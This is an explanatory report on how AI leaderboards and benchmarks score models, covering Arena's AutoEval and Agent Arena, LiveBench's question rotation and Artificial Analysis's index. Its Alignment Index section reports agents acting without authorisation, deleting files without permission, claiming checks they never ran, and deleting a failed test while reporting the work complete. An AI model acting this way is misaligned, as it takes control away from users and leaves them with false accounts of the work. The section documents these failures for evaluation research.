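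AutoEval has not put every new model on the main board immediately. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but the model did not join the text leaderboard until 19 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's changelog.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score all the models released after that. The rank correlation with the live scores was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores were well inside the live confidence intervals. Arena also compared pairs from a group of more than 40 models. AutoEval scored the better model higher in over 90% of pairs with a true gap of more than 10 points, and in every pair with a gap of more than 15.

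The pairwise result is impressive, because a 15-point lead means an expected win rate of only 52.2%. The correlation is weaker evidence, because most of the models on a long list are far apart and easy to put in order. If AutoEval ranked 40 models perfectly except for reversing the top eight, the correlation would still be 0.984 by Spearman's formula, the most common measure of rank correlation.

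Launch-day claims are usually about the top of the list, where the gaps are small. In November, seven points separated first and second place. Arena gives no accuracy figure for gaps between 5 and 10 points, and it considers models within 5 points indistinguishable even with live votes. AutoEval can therefore quickly show that a new model belongs among the leaders, but it can't reliably show that the model is first.

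### What the AutoEval test leaves open

Arena compared the reward model's scores with its own live scores, so the test shows that the model reproduces voters' preferences. It probably reproduces their weaknesses too, such as a taste for long answers and a tendency to miss factual errors. Adding more predicted votes reduces chance error but does not correct these weaknesses, because a reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer will do so in every vote.

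The problem is harder when a developer has optimised a model against the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives slightly too much credit to answers that open with a confident summary. This hardly matters if all models write such openings equally often. But training on the reward model's scores could produce a model that opens every answer that way, and its AutoEval score would then rise more than people's preference for it. The models in Arena's test came out before AutoEval did, so their developers had no AutoEval score to aim for. A high correlation on those models may not hold for models tuned to raise their AutoEval scores.

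Training on predicted preferences can raise a model's rank. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained the image model FLUX.2-dev with a combination of 5 million votes and written criteria, and that the model had reached second place on the live text-to-image board. People cast the votes on that board, so they did like the images, but the result does not show whether a reward model would have overestimated how much they liked them.

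Choosing among variants can cause a milder version of the same problem. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full live test. A developer could easily screen 27 private variants this way, but the reward model would tend to overrate the variant with the highest predicted score, just as the highest score among 27 identical copies tends to be too high.

### AI judges and their own answers

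Arena could instead have used an LLM judge, which means asking a general-purpose language model which of the two answers is better. An LLM judge needs no training on votes, but Arena found that its reward model predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did. None of these three models was new, and GPT-5.6 had joined Arena's boards by mid-July. Arena says the LLM judges struggled most when two strong answers had different merits and neither was clearly better.

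LLM judges may also favour their own answers. In September 2026 Arena compared judges' choices with people's and found that the judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time.

Using human judgements as the baseline is better than counting how often a judge picks its own answers, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win most comparisons. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for confusing real differences in quality with bias, and for assuming that people and language models use a rating scale the same way. They propose a statistical method that separates quality differences from bias.

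Even a gap between judges and people is not all bias, because a judge may notice a mistake in a competitor's answer that the voters missed. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier research mostly used subjective tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge was wrong to prefer its own answer. Many of Arena's prompts are also subjective.

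*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for some of the apparent favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it poorly. It may choose its own wrong answer by mistake, and might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as readily. The researchers therefore compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's in the same situation. They estimate that correcting for this could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%.

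These studies don't contradict Arena's finding that judges and people choose differently, but they suggest that 70% is too high an estimate of favouritism alone. The cause matters for a leaderboard because a judge that simply makes mistakes needs to be replaced by a more capable one, while a judge that favours its own answers should not score them, however capable it is.

AI judges can favour their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, note that leading models can tell their own answers from others' without labels, and study ways to make the answers harder to recognise. Favouritism can also persist when no model judges itself. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour "student" models related to them, such as models from the same family, and that this bias is harder to detect.

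### How Agent Arena scores a session

In Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, users give a task to one agent instead of comparing two answers. The agent consists of a language model and a harness with tools for searching the web, writing files and running commands. The leaderboard ranks the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to use.

Arena chooses the orchestrator at random when a session begins and does not reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback. If people could pick their own model, they might give the hardest tasks to the one they trusted most, which would lower its success rate. Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of tasks and users. The one exception is that Arena may switch models partway through if a response is likely to fail and break the session (Arena, 2026). Such sessions mix the work of two models and make the comparison less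 clear.

In one week before the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8% and planning 10.6%. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. Arena extracted five signals from the session records and changed most of them that autumn.

| Signal | What Arena measured in June 2026 | Change by 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed Success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | New name, Task Completion |
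| Praise vs Complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | None |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction | Now covers every turn that Arena can judge |
| Bash Recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from its own error | New name, Bash Reliability; now measures failures per command |
| Tool Hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Retired |

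For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go because of the model. Arena (2026) calls the method causal tracing. The quantity it estimates is simple:

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

The second average should count each model equally, but some models get more sessions than others. Arena corrects for this by weighting each session. The weight is the model's probability of being chosen if all models were equally likely, divided by its actual probability of being chosen.

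Suppose model A gets half of the sessions and succeeds in 80% of them, while B and C get a quarter each and succeed in 60% and 50%. The plain average is 67.5%, which is too close to A's result because A has the most sessions. Weighting A's sessions by 2/3 and the others by 4/3 gives an average of 63.3%. Relative to that average, A's effect is +16.7 percentage points, B's is −3.3 and C's is −13.3. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, which it doesn't do in its vote rankings, and publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate.

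The headline score, which Arena called net improvement, is the plain average of a model's effects on all the signals. Arena reported that GPT-5.5 at high effort led the 18 entries on the first leaderboard with +10.7%, and Grok 4.3 was last with −25.1%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they average unlike things. In June, calls to nonexistent tools counted as much as the user's approval of the finished work. A model that was 5 points above average on four signals and 45 below on the fifth would have scored −5 overall. Equal weighting is easy to understand, but there is no particular reason it should match a buyer's needs. All the models also run in Arena's own harness, and they may do better or worse in another.

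Until November, a model's score could also fall because a competitor joined. If model D joined the example with a success rate of 90%, the average would rise to 70% and A's effect would drop from +16.7 to +10, even though A's success rate had not changed. On 18 November Arena began to anchor scores to a set of established models to prevent this. It also retired Tool Hallucination because leading models now rarely make that mistake, so each of the four remaining signals counts for 25% instead of 20%. Scores from before that date are not comparable with later ones.

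### How two definitions moved the ranking

Arena's original definition of Steerability counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose two models each take 100 turns. Model A needs 20 corrections and fixes the problem after 16 of them, or 80%. Model B needs four corrections and fixes the problem after three, or 75%. Model A would rank higher, even though its user had to correct it five times as often.

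On 30 September 2026 Arena began counting all the turns it could judge, so that getting something right the first time also earns credit. Repeated corrections count more heavily than a single one that the agent resolves at once. A simplified version of the new rule, which measures only the share of turns that needed no correction, gives B 96% and A 80%, reversing their order although neither model has changed.

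Bash Recovery had the same flaw. Bash is a program for running typed commands, and Arena counted how many more commands an agent ran after an error before one worked. An agent that made one error in 100 commands and needed four attempts to recover scored worse than an agent that made 20 errors and recovered from each at the first attempt. An agent that made no errors got no credit. The next successful command counted as a recovery even if it was unrelated to the error.

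The replacement, from 12 October, measures failures per command. Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its old rules wrongly flagged searches that found nothing and tests that worked as intended, and missed errors inside chains of commands. An LLM judge now looks at the purpose and outcome of each command. Arena reported that many models' scores shifted.

The old definitions also undermined the random assignment. Randomly assigned sessions are comparable as a whole, but the sessions in which something went wrong are not, because the model affects where things go wrong. A strong model may fail only on the hardest tasks, which would make its recoveries harder than a weak model's. The new definitions remove most of this problem by counting sessions without errors. Task Completion may still have it, because users choose whether to click a button, and disappointed users may leave without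 clicking.

The new Bash Reliability score depends on an AI judge, which can make mistakes. There is less room for favouritism, though, because whether a command failed is a more factual question than which of two essays is better.

### The Alignment Index

A user may approve work that an agent has not really done. In June, Arena examined requests with several parts and found that agents had left a part incomplete in 34% of cases and silently dropped one in another 8%. On 8 October it launched the Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The index measures three kinds of failure:

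- Unauthorised action means going beyond what the user asked for or allowed. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled yet, the agent should not schedule it.
- False attribution means crediting the user with something that the evidence contradicts. If an agent offers two options and the user replies "continue", the agent should not claim that the user chose the first.
- Deceptive completion means claiming to have finished when the work is not complete. An example is handing over slides that cover seven of eight points when the user asked for all of them.

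Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and found that newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran.

The first version relied on users objecting to the agent's actions, so it was poor at finding deception, because users who are successfully deceived don't complain. Since 17 November, LLM judges from several AI companies have each reviewed every sampled session in full, including the tool calls and their results. According to Releasebot, Arena counts a failure only when a majority of the judges agree. Arena also tightened its definitions, so some sessions that had passed now count as failures. Most models' failure rates rose, but models that appear in both versions kept broadly the same ranking. The ranking is therefore probably more robust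 than the rates, which are hard to interpret without knowing the date and the definition used.

Using several companies' models as judges limits the influence of any one model's favouritism. A majority vote also reduces errors, but only if the judges make different ones. If three judges each wrongly flag 10% of blameless sessions, and do so independently, a majority will wrongly flag 2.8%. If they all misread the same sessions, the figure stays at 10%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) argues that agreement among AI judges is an unreliable sign that they are correct. Comparing their verdicts with a sample of sessions that people had labelled independently would be a better check.

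*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then listed the conversion as complete. The 2% covers only severe cases, and most come from different software and users than Arena's, so it cannot confirm or refute Arena's rates.

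The October version of the index averaged about 3,300 sessions per model. With that many sessions, a failure rate of 2% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so two models with rates of 2.0% and 2.3% would be practically tied.

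## LiveBench and tests that replace their questions

LiveBench scores models without voters or AI judges. A program checks replies to the benchmark's original questions against known answers. The team planned from the start to keep replacing those questions to limit contamination.

### Where the questions come from

The version in the *LiveBench* paper has 1,000 questions in 18 tasks across six categories. The team loosely aimed for tasks on which the best models would score between 30% and 70%.

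| Category | Tasks (number of questions) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | School competition questions (96); generated algebra and calculus (100); putting formulas back into olympiad proofs (36) |
| Coding | Writing a program (78); finishing a partly written one (50) |
| Reasoning | Truth-tellers and liars (50); zebra puzzles, which are logic grids (50); shapes and space (50) |
| Language | Sorting words into groups (50); correcting typos (50); putting film plots in order (40) |
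| Instruction following | Summarising, paraphrasing or simplifying a news article, or writing a story from it, under set rules (50 each) |
| Data analysis | Naming a column; matching the columns of two tables; converting a table to another format (50 each) |

Much of the material was recent when the team collected it. The plots come from films released since January 2024, the articles from The Guardian, and the tables from the data-sharing sites Kaggle and Socrata. For the typo task, the team takes the summaries of new research papers, corrects any mistakes by hand and has a program insert common misspellings.

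Other tasks are harder versions of old ones. In the original Web of Lies, a model reads a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, then decides whether one person is truthful. Language models scored nearly 100% on it by October 2022. In the new version, the model must judge three people, some of them identified only by where they are, and the puzzle includes up to 19 irrelevant statements. The zebra puzzles come from a generator, and a solver confirms that each has exactly one solution.

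### One question from source to score

The AMC 12A, an American mathematics competition for high school students, came out on 8 November 2023. One problem is to find how many complex numbers z satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The answer is seven, counting zero and the six numbers whose sixth power is 1.

The team rewords competition questions like this one and rearranges the choices where it can, so memorising only the letter from a solutions website doesn't help a model, though memorising "seven" still does. In the LiveBench version, seven is choice E. The prompt includes instructions for the model to guess if it cannot work out the answer, and to write its chosen letter five times in a row. The project's *LiveBench* code page shows that the team stores each question in a file with its category, task and correct answer.

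The model gets one attempt. A program searches the reply for "EEEEE" and gives it 1 point if it finds the string and 0 if it doesn't. For multiple-choice questions it also accepts the answer itself in place of the letter.

Some tasks allow partial credit. If a model puts the 20 sentences of a film plot in an order that needs five edits to correct, it scores 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. The instruction-following score is the average of the share of instructions the model followed and a second number, which is 1 if it followed all of them and 0 if it didn't. A model that follows three out of four scores (0.75 + 0) / 2, or 0.375. Programs have to pass every test. For integrals, algebra software checks whether the model's expression is equivalent to the correct one.

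The team also tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge by having it mark answers to hard questions without seeing the correct ones. It misjudged 38% of its own answers to AMC questions and 42% of those to zebra puzzles. It marked 68% of its puzzle answers as correct, but only 38% were. The team called the study preliminary, and today's models would mark these questions far better because they can solve them. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using an AI judge on questions at the limit of its ability.

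### How automatic marking goes wrong

A program can reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected, so the team accepts several formats and regularly reads samples of answers that the program marked wrong. Even so, the team had to remove a reasoning task called house_traversal after launch, on 25 June 2024, because ambiguous parsing of the answers had made the results misleading, according to a notice on the *LiveBench* code page.

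If a provider's content filter keeps blocking the reply, LiveBench counts the question as wrong. According to the project's instructions, Gemini models were particularly prone to this. The rule is defensible, because a user would also get no answer. But a lower score may reflect the filter rather than the model's ability.

Exact matching can also mark a reasonable answer wrong. In one typo question from the paper, the model must fix the misspellings and change nothing else. The text contains "algebraical", a rare but real word, while the stored answer has "algebraic". A model that left the word alone would get no credit for the whole passage.

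### From 1,000 marks to one score

LiveBench averages a model's question scores within each task, then the task scores within each category, then the category scores. Suppose a model finishes 30 of the 50 partly written programs correctly (60%) and writes 39 of the 78 full programs correctly (50%). Its coding score is 55%, the average of the two task scores, although it got 54% of the 128 coding questions right.

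Here is the last step for o1-preview, the OpenAI model that ranked first in the paper. The six numbers are its scores for coding, data analysis, instruction following, language, mathematics and reasoning.

(50.8 + 64.0 + 74.6 + 68.7 + 62.9 + 67.4) / 6 = 64.7

The next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 58.5 overall, 6 points behind o1-preview, but its coding score of 67.1 was 16 points higher. A programmer choosing between them by overall score would have picked the weaker model for coding.

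Averaging in steps stops a category from dominating the overall score just because it has more questions, but it gives individual questions very different weights. One program-completion question is worth 1/600 of the overall score and one competition mathematics question is worth 1/1,728, so the first counts almost three times as much. With 1,000 questions weighted this way, chance alone gives an overall score a margin of error of up to about 3 points. The margin on the gap between two models can be smaller, because both answer the same questions.

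### The rotation as planned and as carried out

The paper describes monthly updates that replace a sixth of the questions on average, so the whole test would be new about every six months. The team would replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep new questions private for a month, so a sixth of the test would always be unpublished. Scripts can renew almost every task, but someone has to write the spatial questions by hand, and two of the mathematics tasks depend largely on yearly competitions.

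In practice, the updates have been less regular. These are the dated versions that can be traced:

- June 2024: the launch.
- 28 July 2024: the first update, according to a copy of the *LiveBench* code page. It added 90 questions, 50 on spatial reasoning and 40 on coding.
- 25 November 2024: a version that LLM Stats' *LiveBench 20241125* lists separately.
- 25 April 2025: the latest release at the time of writing, according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*.
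- 23 December 2025: a version with 21 tasks, which Oh (2026), in *Position*, analysed.
- Around New Year 2026: a complete overhaul to make the test harder to game, as reported by Aigazine.
- 6 November 2026: the date on the data for LiveBench 2.0, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*.

There may have been other releases between these dates, so the list does not give an exact interval. But the paper reports only two completed updates, although its ranking includes models from late November 2024. A monthly schedule would have produced about five by then. Steel.dev says the test is updated monthly, and the *LiveBench* documentation for a UK government testing package says it is completely refreshed every six months. Both descriptions match the planned schedule better than the actual releases. Epoch AI's description, "periodic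 releases", is more accurate.

The delay weakens the protection. If each release replaces a sixth of the questions, renewing the whole test takes six releases, or a year and a half at one release every three months. If the team publishes new questions after one month, as planned, the test has no private questions for the two months before the next release.

LiveBench 2.0 focuses more on agents than earlier versions did. Five of the seven suites Faisal lists are for agents, covering long agentic work, coding, browser use, research and design. The other two are shorter sets on reasoning and data analysis. If the overall score is still a plain average, agent tasks make up five-sevenths of it. Design work and research reports seldom have a single right answer, so the marking methods in the 2024 paper may not work for those suites.

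### Why the title says "contamination-limited"

In June 2024, LiveBench was described as a "contamination-free" benchmark. The title of the 2025 conference paper used "contamination-limited", which is more accurate. Even under the original plan, five-sixths of the questions would be public at any time, and some were based on material that was already several months old. Training data that ran to the spring of 2024, for example, could have included the AMC 12A questions from November 2023 and their solutions.

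Replacing only some of the questions does little to lower the score of a model that has memorised public ones. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the test and has memorised the answers to half of the public questions. It scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on the private sixth of the test, or about 77% overall. That is still about 17 points too high, though reporting the score on the new questions separately would reveal the problem.

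The paper also distinguishes ordinary contamination from what it calls task contamination, in which the training data contains very similar questions. New questions guard against ordinary contamination much better than against task contamination. For example, next year's school competition will have new problems, but many will use the same techniques as this year's.

### Evidence that fresh questions matter

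Some of the clearest evidence comes from programming competitions, because each problem has a date. The LiveBench paper cites two studies, one of them by the LiveCodeBench team, in which models did much worse on problems published after their training data ended. On earlier problems, their results were closely related to how often a problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

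The link with GitHub would be weak evidence of contamination by itself, since easy problems may also be popular. The drop is harder to explain without contamination. If later problems were simply harder, every model should do worse from the same month. Harder problems could not explain one model's results falling in January and another's in July, each just after that model's training data ends.

LiveCodeBench makes this comparison part of the test. According to systems-analysis.ru, it collects problems from the competition sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and keeps each problem's contest date. Readers can restrict the ranking to problems published after a model's training cutoff or release date. The release date is the safer choice because it doesn't depend on the developer's account of the training data.

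For a fair comparison of two models, the window has to start after the later of their dates. There may be hardly any problems to use for a model released last week, so date windows help least on launch day. New problems also don't prevent saturation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench among its legacy tests.

Researchers can also detect contamination by writing new questions to match an old test. The LiveBench paper cites evidence from a handmade variant of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that several models were fitted too closely to the original. In another study, researchers changed the numbers in an older mathematics test, and some models, including leading ones, did worse.

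LiveBench's own updates are much less informative about contamination. The rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997 for the first two updates, and the average score fell by about 1.2% in total. Successive versions shared most of their questions, so the correlation would have been high even if memorised answers had distorted the ranking. The fall in scores is ambiguous because the team deliberately makes new questions harder. A better test would compare each model's scores on old and new questions and look for models whose scores fall much further than others'.

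### What rotation cannot fix

Replacing questions makes scores from different versions hard to compare. After the overhaul around New Year 2026, Aigazine listed GPT-5.1 at high effort with a score of 73.34. In August, a price-comparison page titled *LiveBench* listed the same model at 78.8%. It also ranked o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, first with 84.6%, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A single version of the test is unlikely to have produced that order, so the page had probably combined scores from different versions or put a score for one category beside overall scores.

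A comparison between LiveBench versions is sound only if the team runs the same model on both. The team's published policy is to re-run models after each update, but it keeps only about 40 to 50 on the leaderboard. So a developer who announces a 10-point gain over last year's model may be comparing scores from two different tests, unless both scores have the same LiveBench release date.

The LiveBench team has published the code that generates its puzzles, so a developer could produce a million zebra puzzles and train on them without seeing a test question. The team tries to counter this by changing that code at each update, which works only if the new puzzles differ from the old ones in more than names and numbers.

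Answers can also leak through web access, since a model that can search may find a published question and its answer without having trained on either. The 2024 team had already cited models that search while answering as a reason to keep its update policy flexible. The problem is more pressing for a test that includes browsing and research suites.

The need for simple marking also limits what the test can measure. The paper gives a request for a travel guide to Hawaii as an example of an unsuitable prompt. On instruction following, LiveBench checks only the set rules, such as the number of paragraphs or a required closing phrase, so a bad summary that obeys them all gets full marks. On olympiad problems, a model puts missing formulas back into a finished proof instead of writing one. As the team argues, a model that can write the proof should find this easy, but filling in the formulas does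 not show that a model can write the proof.

### Keeping the questions private instead

A test's owner can keep the questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on private test sets or held-out answers. Nobody can find a private test's answers online, so the test can stay the same for years and its scores remain comparable.

Outsiders cannot check the questions in a private test. If it has wrong answers, unclear instructions or a faulty marking program, only its owner can notice. Readers can see the "algebraical" problem because LiveBench published both the question and the answer. Publication also lets other people run the test, for example with the UK government package, and see whether they get the same scores.

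Private questions are not completely secret either, because when a company hosts its own model during a test, the questions pass through its servers, as Arena's prompts do. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but it could work out answers or write similar exercises. A fixed private test therefore becomes less secure each time its owner uses it.

LiveBench's original plan combined the two approaches by keeping each question private at first and publishing it later. This is the best arrangement for checking a launch claim if the updates come on time and the newest questions are scored separately. A private test that doesn't change is better for tracking progress over a long period.

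### Current results

*15 Model AI Terbaik 2026 Versi LiveBench, Claude Memimpin* (Jumali, 2026) reported on 30 October 2026 that Claude models held the top three places on LiveBench. By 20 November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was first on LiveBench 2.0, according to Faisal, who took the figures from the tracking site BenchLeader.

| Place | Model | Score | Cost per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|
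| 1 | Gemini 4 Neon | 87.4% | $2.65 |
| 2 (tied) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.9% | $1.94 |
| 2 (tied) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 84.9% | $9.85 |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 83.3% | — |
| 9 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 80.3% | — |
| 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 77.0% | — |

The best model with downloadable weights was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, at 70.3%. Neon also led on browser use with 95.6% and tied with Fable on research at 94.5%. Those scores leave little room for the next models to score higher, so the two suites may soon need harder tasks.

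The data is dated 6 November, but Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Neon all came out later. The date probably refers to the question set, with models added as they were released. Faisal does not give their effort settings, which makes the scores and costs harder to compare with those on other leaderboards.

Neon's 2.5-point lead is weak evidence that it is the best model in general. Oh examined leads in average score on the December 2025 version by comparing the top 20 models in pairs, 190 in all. For each pair, Oh checked three things about the model with the higher average: whether its lead was more than trivial relative to the variation between tasks, whether it did better on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it stayed ahead when a few tasks were removed.

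In 44% of the pairs, the higher-scoring model failed at least one of these tests. It won no more than 12 of the 21 tasks in 39% of the pairs, and removing four or fewer tasks could reverse the order in 36%. The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Failing a test means that the ranking depends on which tasks the team chose, not that the lower-scoring model is better, so a buyer should look at the suite closest to the intended use.

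### The role of Abacus.AI

Abacus.AI, which develops and sells AI products, sponsored the original paper and employed eight of its 18 authors. The others came from Nvidia and several universities. Faisal says Abacus.AI runs LiveBench 2.0.

Abacus.AI has also entered its own models. Its Dracarys2 72B came 14th in the paper's ranking with a score of 50.1, and fourth on coding. The LiveBench team sees the private questions before anyone else, so in principle it could train a model on them. There is no evidence that it did, and 14th place hardly suggests favouritism. Outsiders can recheck the marking, but they can't find out who had access to the questions before publication.

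## How Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis wrote only a few of the tests in its Intelligence Index and takes the rest from other organisations. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. These details come from Artificial Analysis's methodology page.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Grading |
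|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office projects) | 15% | 91 | 1 | AI judges check rubrics and compare pairs of submissions |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | 1 | Program checks the final state of the software |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | 5 | AI judge with a rubric |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real projects) | 15% | 132 | 3 | Tests, and an AI judge with a rubric |
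| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work by typed commands) | 10% | 66 | 3 | Automatic tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 15% | 70 | 3 | Automatic tests |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% | 40 | 5 | The benchmark's official grading server |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | AI judge compares the reply with a stored answer |
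| General | HLE-Diamond (expert exam questions) | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | AI judge compares the reply with a stored answer |

AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience have private tasks or answers, and together they make up the 60% of the index that is private.

Because the tests differ so much in size, individual tasks have very different weights. One CritPt problem is worth a quarter of a point on the index, as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond.

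### From four categories to one number

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is an example of the last step. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculated its category scores under version 5.0 on 2 November 2026 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge.

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

The official total was 26, which doesn't show that the model's score for knowledge work is three times its score for science. The weights work the same way within a category. FrontierCode has 15 of coding's 25 percentage points and Terminal-Bench has 10, so the coding score is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench.

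### Automatic tests: Terminal-Bench 4.0

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed Terminal-Bench with volunteers. In it, a model works on a computer by typing commands. The tasks include repairing software, administering systems and training small models. Each task has its own tests, and the model must pass all of them. The tests run in a separate container so that the model can't tamper with the marking.

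Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks three times and reports pass@1, the share of the 198 attempts that succeed. Suppose a model always solves 30 tasks, solves 12 others in two attempts out of three, and never solves the remaining 24. It succeeds in 90 + 24 = 114 attempts and scores 57.6%. An attempt that passes nine of a task's ten tests earns no credit.

AutomationBench-AA, based on a benchmark from the software company Zapier, gives agents partial credit for tasks in simulated email, sales and accounting programs. An agent that completes three of a task's four objectives scores 0.75, but it scores 0 if it breaks a guardrail, for example by changing a record it should have left alone.

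### Rubrics and AI judges: FrontierCode 2.0

Code can pass its tests and still be too messy for a project to accept, so FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, adds a rubric, a list of criteria that the company wrote with the projects' maintainers. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would reject a change that failed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at medium effort, judges each attempt against the rubric.

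An attempt scores 0 if it fails a blocking check or if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution. Other attempts get a weighted score over all the criteria. A model's score for a task is the average of its three attempts, so attempts that score 0, 0.8 and 1 give 0.6. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model when version 5.0 launched, scored 46%.

GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, is stricter. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all the criteria for its task. A model that met each of 13 criteria 90% of the time, independently, would succeed in only 25% of attempts. So a model with a leading score of 33% may still have met most of the criteria.

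### Comparisons turned into a rating: AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis's own test of office work. Its four scenarios are projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The agent has up to 500 turns and no internet access, and it submits finished files. Later tasks may start from the same reference work for every model, so that earlier mistakes don't carry over.

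AI judges check each submission against a rubric, and they compare pairs of submissions on the quality of the analysis and on presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into head-to-head matches so that it can combine all three results into one Elo rating.

It calculates the ratings with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form, the formula is:

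P(judge prefers A) = q × P(A is better) + (1 − q) × (1 − P(A is better))

Here q is the judge's quality, the chance that it picks the better submission. If q is 0.9 and A's work is better 80% of the time, the judge will prefer A only 74% of the time. The fit recovers the 80% from the 74%, so an unreliable judge does not make two models look closer than they are.

Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 and converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1:

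score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led at the launch of version 5.0 with a rating of 1812, which converts to 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to its index score. A lead of 100 Elo points adds only 0.75 points to the index score, so Opus 5.5's 15-point Elo lead over Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's launch table adds about 0.1 points.

A model's rating can change whenever new competitors join, so Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds the model. Otherwise, old models' index scores would drift without any retesting. Raschka warns that the rating on a model's page may later differ from the frozen one, and the published component scores may then no longer add up to the official total.

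### Accuracy and hallucination: AA-Omniscience

Most exams encourage guessing because they give a wrong answer and a blank the same mark. AA-Omniscience measures both how much a model knows and how often it makes up an answer when it doesn't know, because a person who relies on a chatbot for a drug dose or a legal deadline would much rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong answer.

Its 3,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of correct answers and makes up 10% of the index. The other 5% comes from 1 minus the hallucination rate. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the hallucination rate was the share of incorrect answers among replies not marked correct. The figures below for two imaginary models use that definition.

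| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Incorrect | 1,500 | 330 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 1,320 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% |
| Points added to the index | 5.0 + 0 = 5.0 | 4.5 + 4.0 = 8.5 |

Model B answers slightly fewer questions correctly but gains 3.5 more points, because it declines to answer most of the rest. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score for the test, which subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones. On that score, model A would get 0 and model B would get 34.

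A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so it would get 5 index points, a third of those available here, even though its net score would be 0. No developer is likely to release such a model, but a very cautious model can also gain more on the index than on the net score.

### The settings that all models share

Artificial Analysis gives every model instructions without worked examples and applies these general settings:

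- Temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each token, is 0 for models without extended reasoning and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value.
- The output limit is normally 16,384 tokens for models without extended reasoning. Reasoning models get the highest limit that their developer allows.
- If a provider's service fails, the software retries up to 30 times. Staff then review the questions that still failed, and withhold results that persistent failures have distorted.

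Developers influence the temperature and the output limit, so test conditions differ slightly between models. A model can also lose marks if every service that offers it blocks a question, though Artificial Analysis considers this effect too small to matter.

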